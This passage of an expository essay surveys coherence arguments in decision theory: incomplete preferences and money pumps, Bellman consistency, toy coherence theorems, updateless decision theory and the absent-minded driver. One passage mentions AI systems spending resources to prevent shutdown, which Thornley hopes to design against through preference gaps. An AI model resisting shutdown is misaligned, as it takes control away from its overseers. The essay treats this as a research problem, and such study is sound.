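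Thornley points out that her preferences never forced her to make these trades. He proposes a rule that she must not choose anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up (5, 5), she would refuse (4.9, 4.9) and keep the bet. She doesn't prefer (4.9, 4.9) to the bet, so she can follow the rule without acting against any preference.

He argues that this is always possible if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule could conflict with her preferences only if it required Z because Y is worse than X, even though she prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so both remaining options are worse than X. She would have foreseen this and taken X.

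A commenter noted that the original rule can forbid good choices once the agent learns something new. Suppose the trader turns down a sure 5 for the bet, and then the day turns out sunny, so her bet is worth nothing. If someone still offers her 4.9 for it, she should accept, but the rule forbids this because 4.9 is worse than the 5 she turned down. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime.

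### Whether there are coherence theorems

According to Thornley, many writings on AI safety claim that certain theorems show that any agent who can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser will choose a dominated strategy in some situation. He uses the rule to argue that none of the theorems people cite shows this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives expected utility from completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and its axioms and conclusion don't concern dominated strategies. The same is true of Savage's theorem and the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem, which use other axioms. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem involves dominance, but it assumes that the agent already has complete preferences about what happens in each world.

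In 2022, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Thornley replies that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The argument for completeness assumes that only the options still available can affect whether a choice is rational, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule also considers options it has turned down.

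Several commenters disliked the title because the theorems do exist and concern a kind of coherence, but that dispute is about words. Their more serious objection is that only behaviour matters, and that an agent with a memory and gaps in its preferences will look from the outside like one with complete preferences. For example, after the trader has taken the bet over a sure 5 and refused 4.9, her choices fit any p of at least 5/11.

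Thornley answers that coherence arguments are supposed to predict behaviour, which they can't do without assuming what the agent's preferences are about. Someone who pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if they care about flavours, but not if they care about the sequence of trades. Once we assume that the trader cares about payoffs, we can look for gaps in her preferences by observing her choices. Even after refusing 4.9, she might accept or refuse 5.5.

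*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022) raises a related problem for every money pump. If outcomes include everything the agent cares about, they may include how the agent reached them, so the same outcome may not be able to occur at two points in a series of trades. The essay suggests testing decision rules on an agent that cares only about money, and rejecting any rule that makes such an agent lose money needlessly. This avoids the problem, but extending the results to all other agents assumes that one rule should suit everyone, whatever they want.

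### A contract that fills the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can usually do better by removing them. Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite, and credits Nate Soares with changing his mind.

In one example, two friends share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John therefore vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni.

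They can both gain by giving up some of these vetoes. Suppose they expect 40 chances to move from mushroom to anchovy and, on separate occasions, 80 chances to move from anchovy to pepperoni. John gives up his veto, and a coin toss decides whether David gives up his. On average, 40 pizzas change from mushroom to anchovy and 40 from anchovy to pepperoni. The amount of anchovy stays the same on average, but 40 mushroom pizzas in effect become pepperoni, which both prefer. If David gives up his veto, the pair has a complete ranking of the three toppings. If he keeps it, only pepperoni and anchovy remain unranked against each other, and the pair acts like a single agent that values those two equally and ranks both above mushroom.

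The trader with a range of probabilities can lose in the same way if she makes only exchanges she strictly prefers. Suppose she starts with (4.9, 4.9) and can get (5, 5) only by taking the bet and then exchanging it. She refuses the bet and keeps (4.9, 4.9). Thornley's original rule doesn't help, because she never had a chance to turn down (5, 5).

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes a broader rule called Caprice. An agent should avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by all of the agent's standards and better by at least one, and may choose arbitrarily among the rest. A trader following this rule who foresees both offers would not stay at 4.9.

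Wentworth replies that an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades it will be offered. Thornley extends the rule to uncertain offers. Suppose the trader holds (4.9, 4.9) and can swap it for the bet, (11, 0). If she does, there is an even chance that someone will later offer her (5, 5) for the bet. If she plans to accept that offer, taking the bet gives her the average of (5, 5) and (11, 0), which is (8, 2.5). This is worth between 4.7 and 5.8 to her, a range that includes the 4.9 she already has, so she may take the bet or refuse it, and neither choice is dominated.

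He adds that an agent who doesn't foresee a better offer has no reason to change its preferences because of it. Pressure to fill the gaps could still come from a far-sighted designer, or from a training process, that shapes an agent that doesn't think ahead, but filling a gap may not help. Suppose an agent has a gap between options A and B, with a 50% chance that keeping A will turn out to be the mistake and a 50% chance that keeping B will. The agent then has a 50% chance of making a mistake however the designer fills the gap.

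Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an informal sketch. They add that it might fail if the two friends disagreed about which offers to expect, because the friends might then not agree on the odds in the contract.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalised the defence of gaps as a set of theorems. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit it to. Under the proposed rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable when it chooses, and may follow any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of those plans. For the trader who starts with (5, 5), the possible plans end in (5, 5), the bet or (4.9, 4.9). She may follow either of the first two but not the third.

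Petersen proves that this rule makes an agent invulnerable when it knows the possible sequences of choices, even if chance affects which one occurs. The proof covers agents that reason backwards from the end. It also covers agents that reconsider their plans at each step, provided the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no circle in which it weakly prefers each option to the next and strictly prefers at least one.

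Because each choice limits the later ones, the rule might lead the agent to act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling, and argues that it doesn't happen in any way that matters when the agent knows the possible sequences of choices. For example, suppose a mule can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water.

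Some trammelling can occur when options appear that the agent had not imagined, but Petersen proves a limit on it. If the options are grouped into classes so that two options are comparable exactly when they share a class, at least as many options remain open to arbitrary choice as there are classes. This result requires comparability to be transitive, so it doesn't cover the trader with a range of probabilities, who is one of the simplest kinds of agent with gaps. She can compare the bet with a sure 3, and a sure 3 with a sure 5, but not the bet with a sure 5.

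In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan arbitrarily and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replies that one choice doesn't reveal a preference, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same menu again.

The disagreement matters because Thornley hopes to use gaps to design an AI that has no preference about when people shut it down, and so wouldn't spend resources to cause or prevent a shutdown. Wentworth wants the gap to show in what the AI actually does, not just in the plans it could have chosen at the start.

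A simple case shows that each side is partly right. Suppose the trader with the range from 0.4 to 0.6 gets one chance to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The price is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.55. Both prices are within her range, so she may buy or refuse at either. If she tosses a coin to decide at either price, her average payoff is 0.25 if it rains and −0.25 if it doesn't. If she buys only at 0.45, the averages are 0.275 and −0.225, which are better whether or not it rains. Remembering what she has turned down can't help her here, because she sees only one price.

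If she compares whole plans in advance, she can reject the plan with the two coin tosses and choose arbitrarily among the rest, such as never buying, buying only at 0.45, or buying at both prices. Never buying fits a p of at most 0.45, buying at both prices fits a p of at least 0.55, and buying only at 0.45 fits any p in between. She doesn't need complete preferences to avoid a dominated plan. But because she has a single payoff for each world, the hyperplane argument applies to her plans as well, and any undominated plan she picks will look like the plan of someone who had settled on a probability.

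## Consistency over time and the final values it leaves open

So far, the payoffs from the trader's decisions have added up. Often, though, each choice puts her in a new position from which she makes the next choice, and she cares only about where she ends up. To be consistent over time, she has to value each position as highly as the best position she can reach from it. This requirement is called the Bellman condition, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

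### How each value depends on the next

John Wentworth, who co-wrote the argument for filling gaps in preferences, explains the condition in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) using the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). Each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program can save time by storing the numbers it has already worked out in a table, called a cache. If an error changes the 8 to 11, we can detect it from three neighbouring entries, because 3 + 5 is not 11. Wentworth calls a cache coherent if it passes every local check of this kind.

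But the checks do not determine the numbers. The list 2, 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18 also passes the checks. To get the Fibonacci numbers, we also have to specify that the list starts with 1 and 1. Mathematicians call this extra information a boundary condition.

Wentworth then describes a game in which a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. Only the final number earns points. From 23, for example, the player can stay at 23 or move to 22, 25 or 70. Let V(s, t) be the highest final score the player can still reach from the number s at time t. Then

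V(23, 5) = max{V(22, 6), V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(70, 6)}.

In general, V(s, t) is the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the positions s′ the player can reach from s in one move.

This equation is the same whatever the player wants. Someone who earns n points for finishing on n should move from 23 to 70 on the last turn. Someone who earns 100 − n points should move to 22 instead, for a score of 78. The two players have opposite goals, but both can satisfy the Bellman condition at every step. Their goals enter only through the final values, which are the boundary condition here. Once we have those, we can work backwards to find all the earlier values, and the player does best by always moving to the number with the highest value.

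People's values may not satisfy the condition. Wentworth points out that we pick up many of them from others, for instance when someone tells us that broccoli is healthy. If someone convinces us that spreading a certain idea is very important, we may spread it even though doing so doesn't help us get anything else we want.

An agent can act on values that violate the condition and still maximise a utility function over final outcomes. Suppose an error doubles every value stored for time 6. The equation linking times 5 and 6 now fails, but the player compares only values for the same time, so its moves don't change. Wentworth's conclusion that such an agent maximises no such function is therefore slightly too strong, and we need to look at an agent's moves to find out whether it is maximising something.

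### Three towns and 27 policies

Suppose the trader is in one of three towns, X, Y or Z, at the end of the season. She can stay or drive to either of the others, and she cares only about where she spends the winter. A deterministic policy, meaning one that involves no randomness, gives one destination for each starting town, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such policies.

If all three towns are equally valuable to her, every policy is optimal. We therefore ask which policies are optimal for some final values that are not all equal. Since she can reach any town from any other, a policy is optimal only if each destination it uses has the highest value or ties for it.

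| Destinations used | Number of policies | Example: where she goes from X, Y and Z | Final values that fit the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | X, X, X | X highest, alone or tied |
| Two | 18 | X, Y, X | X and Y tied for highest |
| Three | 6 | X, Y, Z | all three equal |

The six policies in the last row are the permutations, which never send her to the same town from two different starting points. One of them is to stay wherever she is. These six policies are optimal only if all three towns are equally good, so if she can break ties however she likes, 21 policies pass.

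Wentworth also considers a stricter test, in which an agent must choose randomly between tied options. A deterministic policy can then be optimal only if there are no ties. This leaves three policies: always go to X, always go to Y, and always go to Z. The Bellman condition does not determine which of these an agent follows.

Even if we know which of the three she follows, we do not know her final values. "Always go to X" fits values of 5, 1 and 0 for X, Y and Z, but also values of 5, 0 and 1. If snow closes the roads into X while she is in Y, she stays in Y under the first set of values and drives to Z under the second.

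The treatment of ties matters more as the number of towns grows. With ten towns there are ten billion policies. If she can break ties freely, the test rules out only the 3.6 million permutations, or about one policy in 2,756. If ties are forbidden, it rules out all but ten policies.

Forbidding ties can also rule out too much. Suppose she has time for two drives. Wherever the first one takes her, she can still reach the best town on the second, so all her options for the first drive tie. No deterministic policy can then pass the stricter test, although there is nothing wrong with picking a road. If ties can be broken freely, any first drive is acceptable and 21 of the 27 rules for the second one pass, so 567 of the 729 policies pass.

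### The toy coherence theorem

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), Wentworth and David Lorell generalise this test to any number of steps. The agent acts in a deterministic Markov decision process, where its current state and action determine its next state, and it gets no payoff until the final step. Some policies are optimal only if all the final states have equal value. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these are exactly the policies whose choices reveal inconsistent preferences connecting all the final states.

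Suppose the agent could move to either P or Q from each of two states, and its policy picks P in one and Q in the other. If the policy is optimal, the first choice means P is worth at least as much as Q, and the second means Q is worth at least as much as P, so their values are equal. Suppose also that the policy leads from P to the final state p, and from Q to the final state q. An optimal policy reaches the best final state available, so p is worth the same as P, and q the same as Q. Therefore p and q have equal values.

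Equalities like this can form a chain. If one inconsistency makes p and q equal and another makes q and r equal, all three are equal. Once the chain includes every final state, the policy is consistent only with final values that are all the same.

For the converse, we put final states into the same group if the agent's choices force their values to be equal. Circles count here as well as direct reversals. Take an example from *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, in which someone chooses a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie. No two of these choices involve the same pair, but together they imply

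V(cookie) ≥ V(pizza) ≥ V(carrot) ≥ V(cookie),

so the three values must be equal. (If ties are forbidden, the signs become strict and no values fit at all.) Once we have merged all such circles, the remaining preferences between groups contain none. We can therefore rank the groups and number them from worst to best. These numbers are final values for which the policy is optimal, and if there are at least two groups, they are not all equal. For the policy X, Y, X in the table, X and Y form one group with a value of 1, and Z is on its own with a value of 0.

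The theorem holds even if nobody makes the agent any offers. The diner with circular tastes in pizza loses money only if someone proposes the trades. But for at least one starting point, a trader who always stays put will spend the winter in a worse town than she could have reached, unless she values all the towns equally. Wentworth and Lorell use this to answer people who object that nobody will try to exploit them.

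The theorem also extends to agents who are only nearly optimal. If towns X, Y and Z are worth 10, 9.5 and 9, a trader who always stays put never falls more than 1 short of the best result. In general, staying put comes within a given margin of the best result from every town if and only if no two towns differ in value by more than that margin.

Uncertainty is a bigger problem. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof could easily allow for moves with random outcomes, but that it fails completely if the agent is unsure which state it is in. The trader's best move from Y then depends on both where she is and what she knows, so we can't assign a single value to being in Y. She may also want to do things just to help her remember, like leaving herself a note. An ideal theorem would derive both her probabilities and her values from her choices, but this one doesn't include probabilities in its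 setup.

### When paths never rejoin

How many policies the condition excludes depends on the map. The commenter dx26, who had already proposed a measure of coherence in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024), noticed that every deterministic policy satisfies the condition if paths can split but never rejoin.

Suppose the trader comes to a fork, and each branch leads to another fork, so that four roads end in four different villages. A policy gives a turn at each of the three forks, which makes eight policies. Say she turns left at the start, right if she is at the left-hand fork, and left if she is at the right-hand one. We can find final values that fit by giving each village minus one point for every turn on the way there that departs from her policy:

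| Route to the village | Departures from her policy | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 0 | 0 |
| Left, then left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, then left | 1 | −1 |
| Right, then right | 2 | −2 |

At every fork, her turn leads to a better village than any she could reach by turning the other way. Even if ties are forbidden, the same method works for the other seven policies and for any map on which only one road leads to each place. If two roads led to the same village, one might involve more departures than the other, and the village could not have both values.

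dx26 applied this to language models, whose state we can take to be the text so far. Since a model adds one piece of text at a time, there is only one way to build up any given passage. Every deterministic language model therefore counts as coherent, a result dx26 found unsatisfying.

In the comments on the toy theorem, Steven Byrnes made the same point for an agent that always starts in the same place, and Wentworth agreed that it was technically correct. Byrnes argued that in the real world, paths do rejoin, as far as anyone can measure. For example, someone who wants a ledger to show a particular history on 1 January 2050 could do whatever they like for 25 years and then hack into the ledger and change it. If nobody could possibly alter the ledger, Byrnes would say that their preference is really about the whole course of events, and the ledger is just a way of implementing it.

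Paths that diverge may never rejoin at the level of individual molecules, because the laws of physics preserve information. Byrnes therefore grants that a wish never to use one's little finger could, in principle, be an immensely complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. Wentworth replied that the theorem assumes an agent that can observe the entire state at every step, and no real agent can observe every molecule.

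### Utility over whole histories

We can prevent paths from rejoining on any map by including the agent's history in each state. Suppose the trader cares about where she started as well as where she spends the winter. Then there are nine final states instead of three, such as "in Y, having started in X", and no two starting towns lead to the same one. All 27 policies pass, even if ties are forbidden. For instance, staying put is optimal if the three final states in which she hasn't moved have a value of 1 and the other six have a value of 0.

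Another commenter on the toy theorem illustrated this with a building that has two doors and two prize rooms, A and B, both accessible from either door. Someone who goes to A from the front door and B from the side door seems inconsistent, but the choices make sense if going straight ahead earns a bonus. Suppose A is worth 5, B is worth 4, and the bonus is 3. If A is straight ahead from the front door and B is straight ahead from the side door, going straight scores 8 from the front door, where turning scores 4, and 7 from the side door, where turning scores 5. Wentworth agreed with this analysis.

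The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used a general version of the construction. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Define U(h, a) as 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps, the agent scores 10 by following its policy, and any other course of action scores at most 9. So the agent maximises the total of U, whatever its policy is.

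This means that even the diner who keeps paying to swap pizzas in a circle is coherent, as is a robot that only twitches. Shah concluded that we can't infer that an AI will pursue goals, in the ordinary sense, just from knowing that it is coherent.

### Whether there is a pressure towards goals

AI Impacts accepts Shah's logical point but argues that coherence could still tend to make agents more goal-directed, because agents with inconsistent preferences lose things they want and so have a reason to change. Its analysis follows Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021).

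An inconsistent agent will become more consistent only if several conditions hold. It has to be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be hard if it involves many preferences at once. The likely losses have to be large enough to matter to the agent, and it has to treat them as a reason to become more consistent. It might instead decide that losing money is fine, since each trade that led to the loss was good. Finally, it must be able to change its own preferences, unless someone else, such as its designer, changes them for it. AI Impacts acknowledges that the pressure towards consistency may often be too weak to make any difference.

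If an agent does change, AI Impacts expects its new preferences to resemble its old ones. Take a creature that is indifferent about trading anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a desire to ride a dolphin, or to want one exact sequence of trades for its own sake. It will also waste less. A company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans achieves less than one that sticks with any of them. So AI Impacts thinks that becoming more coherent will usually make an agent more effective at pursuing something, and will rarely produce one that only twitches.

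This is plausible for a creature that already cares about balls. The prediction depends on that starting point, because a robot whose only preference is for twitching is already coherent and has no reason to change. Consistency also gives no reason to choose a price of twelve over eleven or fourteen, just as it didn't determine Robert's price per life.

### Who chooses what the values are about

Wentworth and Lorell think that people who call coherence empty because any behaviour maximises some utility function have usually misunderstood it. They except Shah, who they say knew that argument was misleading on its own and was using it to make a different point. In their view, the question is whether an agent maximises utility over some specific set of things, which in the theorem are the states at the end of the process.

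They compare this to an electric field. We can produce any field by placing charges wherever we like, but only certain fields can occur in a vacuum, where there are no charges. Rewards along the way are like charges. If someone pays the trader enough for staying put, staying put is optimal, however much better another town would be. More generally, large enough rewards at each step can make any policy optimal. The Bellman condition restricts behaviour only in the stretches between rewards, when the agent is working towards a later one. An agent that fails the test may still be maximising something, but it must be something more immediate.

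keith_wynroe, another commenter, accepted the theorem but questioned how people use it. In the kind of conversation he had in mind, someone warns that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be a utility maximiser, and that utility maximisers are dangerous. A sceptic replies that we can describe anything as a utility maximiser, including things that are obviously harmless. The first person then says that only utility functions over certain kinds of outcome count. That may make the remaining maximisers look dangerous, but it doesn't show that a real AI will be one of them. He added that coherence theorems usually start with preferences and derive a utility function from them, whereas this one assumes from the start that the agent assigns values to outcomes.

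Wentworth replied that he used to restrict the outcomes to resources people care about, because developers will train AI systems to use those efficiently. He now prefers to restrict the outcomes to things far away in space or time. A system can have much influence on such things, for example by making and carrying out long-term plans, only if it behaves roughly as if it were maximising a utility function over them. This restriction requires a notion of space and time, but no list of resources.

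keith_wynroe was not convinced that distance is enough. If we can describe distant outcomes however we like, we can take any system, see what effects it eventually has, and define its goal as producing exactly those effects. A commenter called dxu answered that such goals would take an astronomically long time to write down. Changing the language would hardly help, because a language in which they were short would itself be astronomically complicated. keith_wynroe replied that two languages can rank goals very differently even if it takes only a short program to translate between them. He also doubted that every strange goal would be so long, since we could pick out some odd physical system that exists today and describe its effects as a goal.

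The case of the three towns supports his claim that much depends on the choice of outcomes. To apply dx26's measure of coherence, we divide how often each policy is best for randomly picked values by how often we would get it by picking policies at random. With one random value for each town, "always go to X" is best a third of the time, compared with 1/27 for a random pick, so it scores 9. The other two policies that always use one destination also score 9, and the remaining 24 score 0. But if we pick a separate value for each of the nine combinations of start and finish, all 27 policies are equally likely to be best, so they all score 1.

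Byrnes suggested asking directly whether anyone is likely to build AI systems that care about the distant future. The answer depends on developers and their methods, so no one can derive it from a theorem.

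## Several policies that are each consistent with themselves

An agent with a fixed prior and a fixed value for every outcome may still have several acceptable policies if we check its decisions only one at a time. Suppose the trader must turn left or right at each of two junctions. Two left turns take her to a market where she earns 10, and two right turns take her to one where she earns 6. Any other route ends at a closed road, and she earns nothing. She can tell the junctions apart, but at the second she has forgotten which way she turned at the first.

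Suppose her policy is to turn right at both junctions, which earns 6. If she changed only one of the turns, she would earn 0. The policy is therefore self-consistent, meaning that she can't improve any one decision while the rest of the policy stays the same. But turning left at both junctions earns 10. This is the ex ante optimal policy, the one that scores best when she compares whole policies before setting out.

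A third self-consistent policy is to turn left with probability 3/8 at each junction. At each one, a left turn then earns 10 × 3/8 = 3.75 on average and a right turn earns 6 × 5/8 = 3.75, so changing one turn doesn't change her average earnings.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives an example with the same structure. The problem arises because the agent forgets. If the trader remembered her first turn, the Bellman condition would require her to turn left after a left turn and right after a right turn, and knowing this, she would start with a left turn. More generally, if an agent has perfect recall, meaning it never forgets what it has learned or done, its policy is optimal when it can't improve the policy by changing any single decision, including decisions at points the policy would never reach.

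The agent can be a forgetful person or, in an older interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein mention, an organisation whose members share the same interests but can't communicate. Two drivers who each choose one turn and can't phone each other would also have the trader's problem.

### Junctions that look alike

Now suppose the trader can't tell which junction she is at. She can't plan a different turn for each, so her policy is a single probability q of turning left. Her expected payoff is

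10q² + 6(1 − q)² = 16q² − 12q + 6,

which has a slope of 32q − 12. The first-order condition for a maximum is that the slope is zero or, at either end of the range, that she could only raise her payoff by moving q outside the range. Three policies meet it:

| q | Slope | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | 6 |
| 3/8 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |

The payoff curve is U-shaped with its minimum at q = 3/8, so the worst policy she could choose meets the condition. If she always turns right, small increases in q make her worse off. Raising q from 0 to 0.1 lowers her payoff from 6 to 4.96, and her payoff doesn't exceed 6 until q is above 3/4. A trader who improved her policy in small steps would end up always turning right if she started below 3/8 and always turning left if she started above it.

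### Two copies that must choose differently

Wei Dai found a similar problem in his own updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*. In the first version, UDT1, the agent receives an input and chooses the output with the highest expected utility, judged by its prior rather than by what it has since observed. The later essay *UDT1.01* quotes Wei Dai's explanation that he had assumed this would somehow produce the best overall strategy, until he found an apparent counterexample.

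In his example, an agent has two copies. One receives the number 1 and the other the number 2, and each has to answer A or B without communicating. The payoff is 20 if their answers differ and 0 if they match. Of the four policies without randomness, two give the same answer to both numbers and earn nothing. The other two, "A for 1, B for 2" and "B for 1, A for 2", both earn 20.

Suppose the copy with the number 1 thinks the other copy is equally likely to answer A or B. Either answer then has an expected payoff of 10. If it breaks the tie alphabetically, it answers A. But the other copy reasons the same way and also answers A, so they earn nothing.

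Wei Dai's repair, UDT1.1, is to choose a whole policy and then look up the answer in it. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states this formally. For every function f from inputs to outputs, the agent computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

The sum is over the possible courses of events E. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the agent's estimate of how likely E is if it implements f. The agent finds the function f\* with the highest total and, when it receives input X, returns f\*(X). Since the calculation of f\* doesn't use X, both copies find the same f\*.

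Two policies still tie at 20, but if both copies take the alphabetically first of the two, they will both follow "A for 1, B for 2" and earn 20. The same rule failed when each copy applied it to its own answer. Expected utility doesn't favour this policy over the reverse one, so the agent's designer has to supply the rule.

UDT1.1 also helps when one self-consistent policy is better than another. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability r that it would have taken $10 in that other case. Taking $10 then has an expected payoff of $10r, and taking $20 has an expected payoff of $20(1 − r), so a UDT1 agent takes $10 if r is above 2/3. A UDT1.1 agent compares taking $10 in both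 cases with taking $20 in both, and chooses $20.

### Whether UDT1 needed the repair

In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that Wei Dai's example doesn't show a fault in UDT1, because the theory doesn't specify how an agent should estimate the consequences of its outputs. A UDT1 agent would succeed with suitable estimates, for example if each copy were certain that the other would follow "A for 1, B for 2". Another participant called this cheating, because we could make an agent give any answer, right or wrong, by choosing its estimates.

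The first participant then proposed three conditions on the estimates, none of which refers to the right answer. Each copy must be certain of what will happen, correct about it, and correct about what would have happened if it alone had answered differently. If both copies answered A, the copy with the number 1 would have known that the other copy was going to answer A and that answering B would earn 20, so it would have answered B. The same argument rules out both copies answering B, which leaves only the two successful policies.

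The critic asked which of these two the agent should expect, and why it should be certain of either when nothing favours one over the other. The proponent accepted that a designer would need a further rule, such as alphabetical order, and wasn't confident that the conditions would work in other games.

That doubt was justified, because the three conditions amount to self-consistency. An agent that meets them can't improve its policy by changing just one answer. The conditions are sufficient in Wei Dai's example because every self-consistent policy without randomness is also optimal there. In the coin example, an agent that always takes $10, and knows that it does, meets all three conditions but misses the $20.

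Choosing a whole policy works because the two copies want the same thing. Wei Dai also described a harder case with two agents that are identical except for their preferences. If one chooses C and the other D, the agent that chose C gets 4 and the agent that chose D gets 5. If they make the same choice, both get nothing. He could find no principled way for them to decide who should choose D. An alphabetical rule would decide it if both accepted the rule, but unlike the copies, these agents have opposite preferences about which rule to use.

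### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a driver in a bar is planning his journey home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he ends up in a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. The second exit takes him home, for a payoff of 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel, for a payoff of 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one.

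If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he never does, he gets 1. He can do better by chance. If he exits with probability x whenever he reaches an intersection, his expected payoff is

4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)²,

which is highest at x = 1/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now suppose he sets off with this plan and reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first one, and he reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips. Over many trips, three-fifths of the intersections he comes to are therefore first ones, so it seems natural for him to believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. Suppose he can now choose a new x for this intersection and any later one. His expected payoff is

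0.6[4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)²] + 0.4[4x + (1 − x)].

His expected payoff is 1.6 if he keeps to x = 1/3, but 1.8 if he changes to x = 2/3. So he wants to abandon his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew all along that he would reach an intersection.

Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy time consistent if the agent never has a reason to change the rest of it in this way. The driver's only time-consistent policy is to exit with probability 5/9. Judged from the bar, that policy is worth only about 1.19, so time consistency rules out the best plan.

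Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a weaker test, modified multiself consistency. The driver may change what he does at this intersection, but he assumes that he will follow the original plan if he reaches another. If the plan is to exit with probability 1/3, exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first intersection and 1 if he is at the second, which also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to change. They prove that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test. For the driver, no other policy passes, because his payoff curve has a single peak. For the trader whose junctions look alike, all three policies pass.

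In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox, although the driver's considerations at the planning stage differ from those on the road. In their view, a driver at one intersection can determine only what he does there. He knows that the same reasoning applies at the other intersection, but he can coordinate the two decisions only before he sets out. The resulting test, which they call action-optimality, is the same as the modified multiself test.

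Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption is plausible but not the only one possible. They find it just as mysterious that a driver should treat his present choice as no evidence about what he will do later in the same circumstances. They don't settle on a single resolution.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two agents, each equally likely to reach an intersection first. If both agents use the same rule, the only self-consistent one is to exit with probability 1/3. If they can use different rules, it is also self-consistent for one always to exit and the other never to. Half the time, the one who exits comes second and gets home, so the average payoff is 2. As in Wei Dai's example, there are two such policies, depending on which agent exits. The driver in the original story can't use either, because he can't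 tell at an intersection which agent he is.

The table shows which policies pass each test. The numbers are probabilities of turning left for the trader and of exiting for the driver.

| What the agent may change | Trader, junctions she can tell apart | Trader, junctions that look alike | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole policy, before setting out | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The rule for all situations that look alike | 0, 3/8 or 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
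| This turn and all later ones | 1 | 0 or 1 | 5/9 |
| This turn only | 0, 3/8 or 1 | 0, 3/8 or 1 | 1/3 |

In the third row, always turning right passes when the junctions look alike, because the trader may already have made her first turn. Switching to left from now on earns 10 if she is at the first junction but 0 if she is at the second. That averages 5, less than the 6 she gets by keeping to her plan.

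### Changing a plan without remembering the change

When the trader can tell the junctions apart, time consistency rules out turning right twice, because at the first junction she can decide to turn left at both. But she will have forgotten this decision by the second junction. Battigalli (1997), in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, asks how an agent can change what it will do later if it won't know that the plan has changed.

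In his example, an agent can stop at once and take 3, or play a game. If she plays, she sees which of two equally likely events, l or r, has occurred. She can then take 2 or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the event and has to guess it. A correct guess earns 5 after l and 6 after r, and a wrong guess earns nothing. The best plan is to play, take 2 after l, go on after r, and guess r. It earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 on average.

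This plan is not time consistent in Piccione and Rubinstein's sense, because after seeing l the agent would like to go on and guess l, which would earn her 5 instead of 2. Battigalli objects that when the agent came to guess, she would remember only the original plan. She would conclude from it that the event was r, guess r, and get nothing.

He therefore proposes constrained time consistency. When the agent reconsiders her plan, she may change her present action and anything she would do at points the plan never reaches, but she must expect to follow the plan at any later point it does reach. Battigalli proves that every optimal plan is constrained time consistent. The reverse is false if the agent can forget. For example, she could plan to go on after l, take 2 after r, and guess l. This plan earns only 3.5, but she would have no reason to change it on the way. With perfect recall, constrained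 time consistency is equivalent to optimality.

Piccione and Rubinstein accept his condition for a team that can't communicate well, but point out that someone may be able to pass on an order without the reasons for it. An officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell them whether to fire. Similarly, an agent may forget what she saw but remember what she decided to do.

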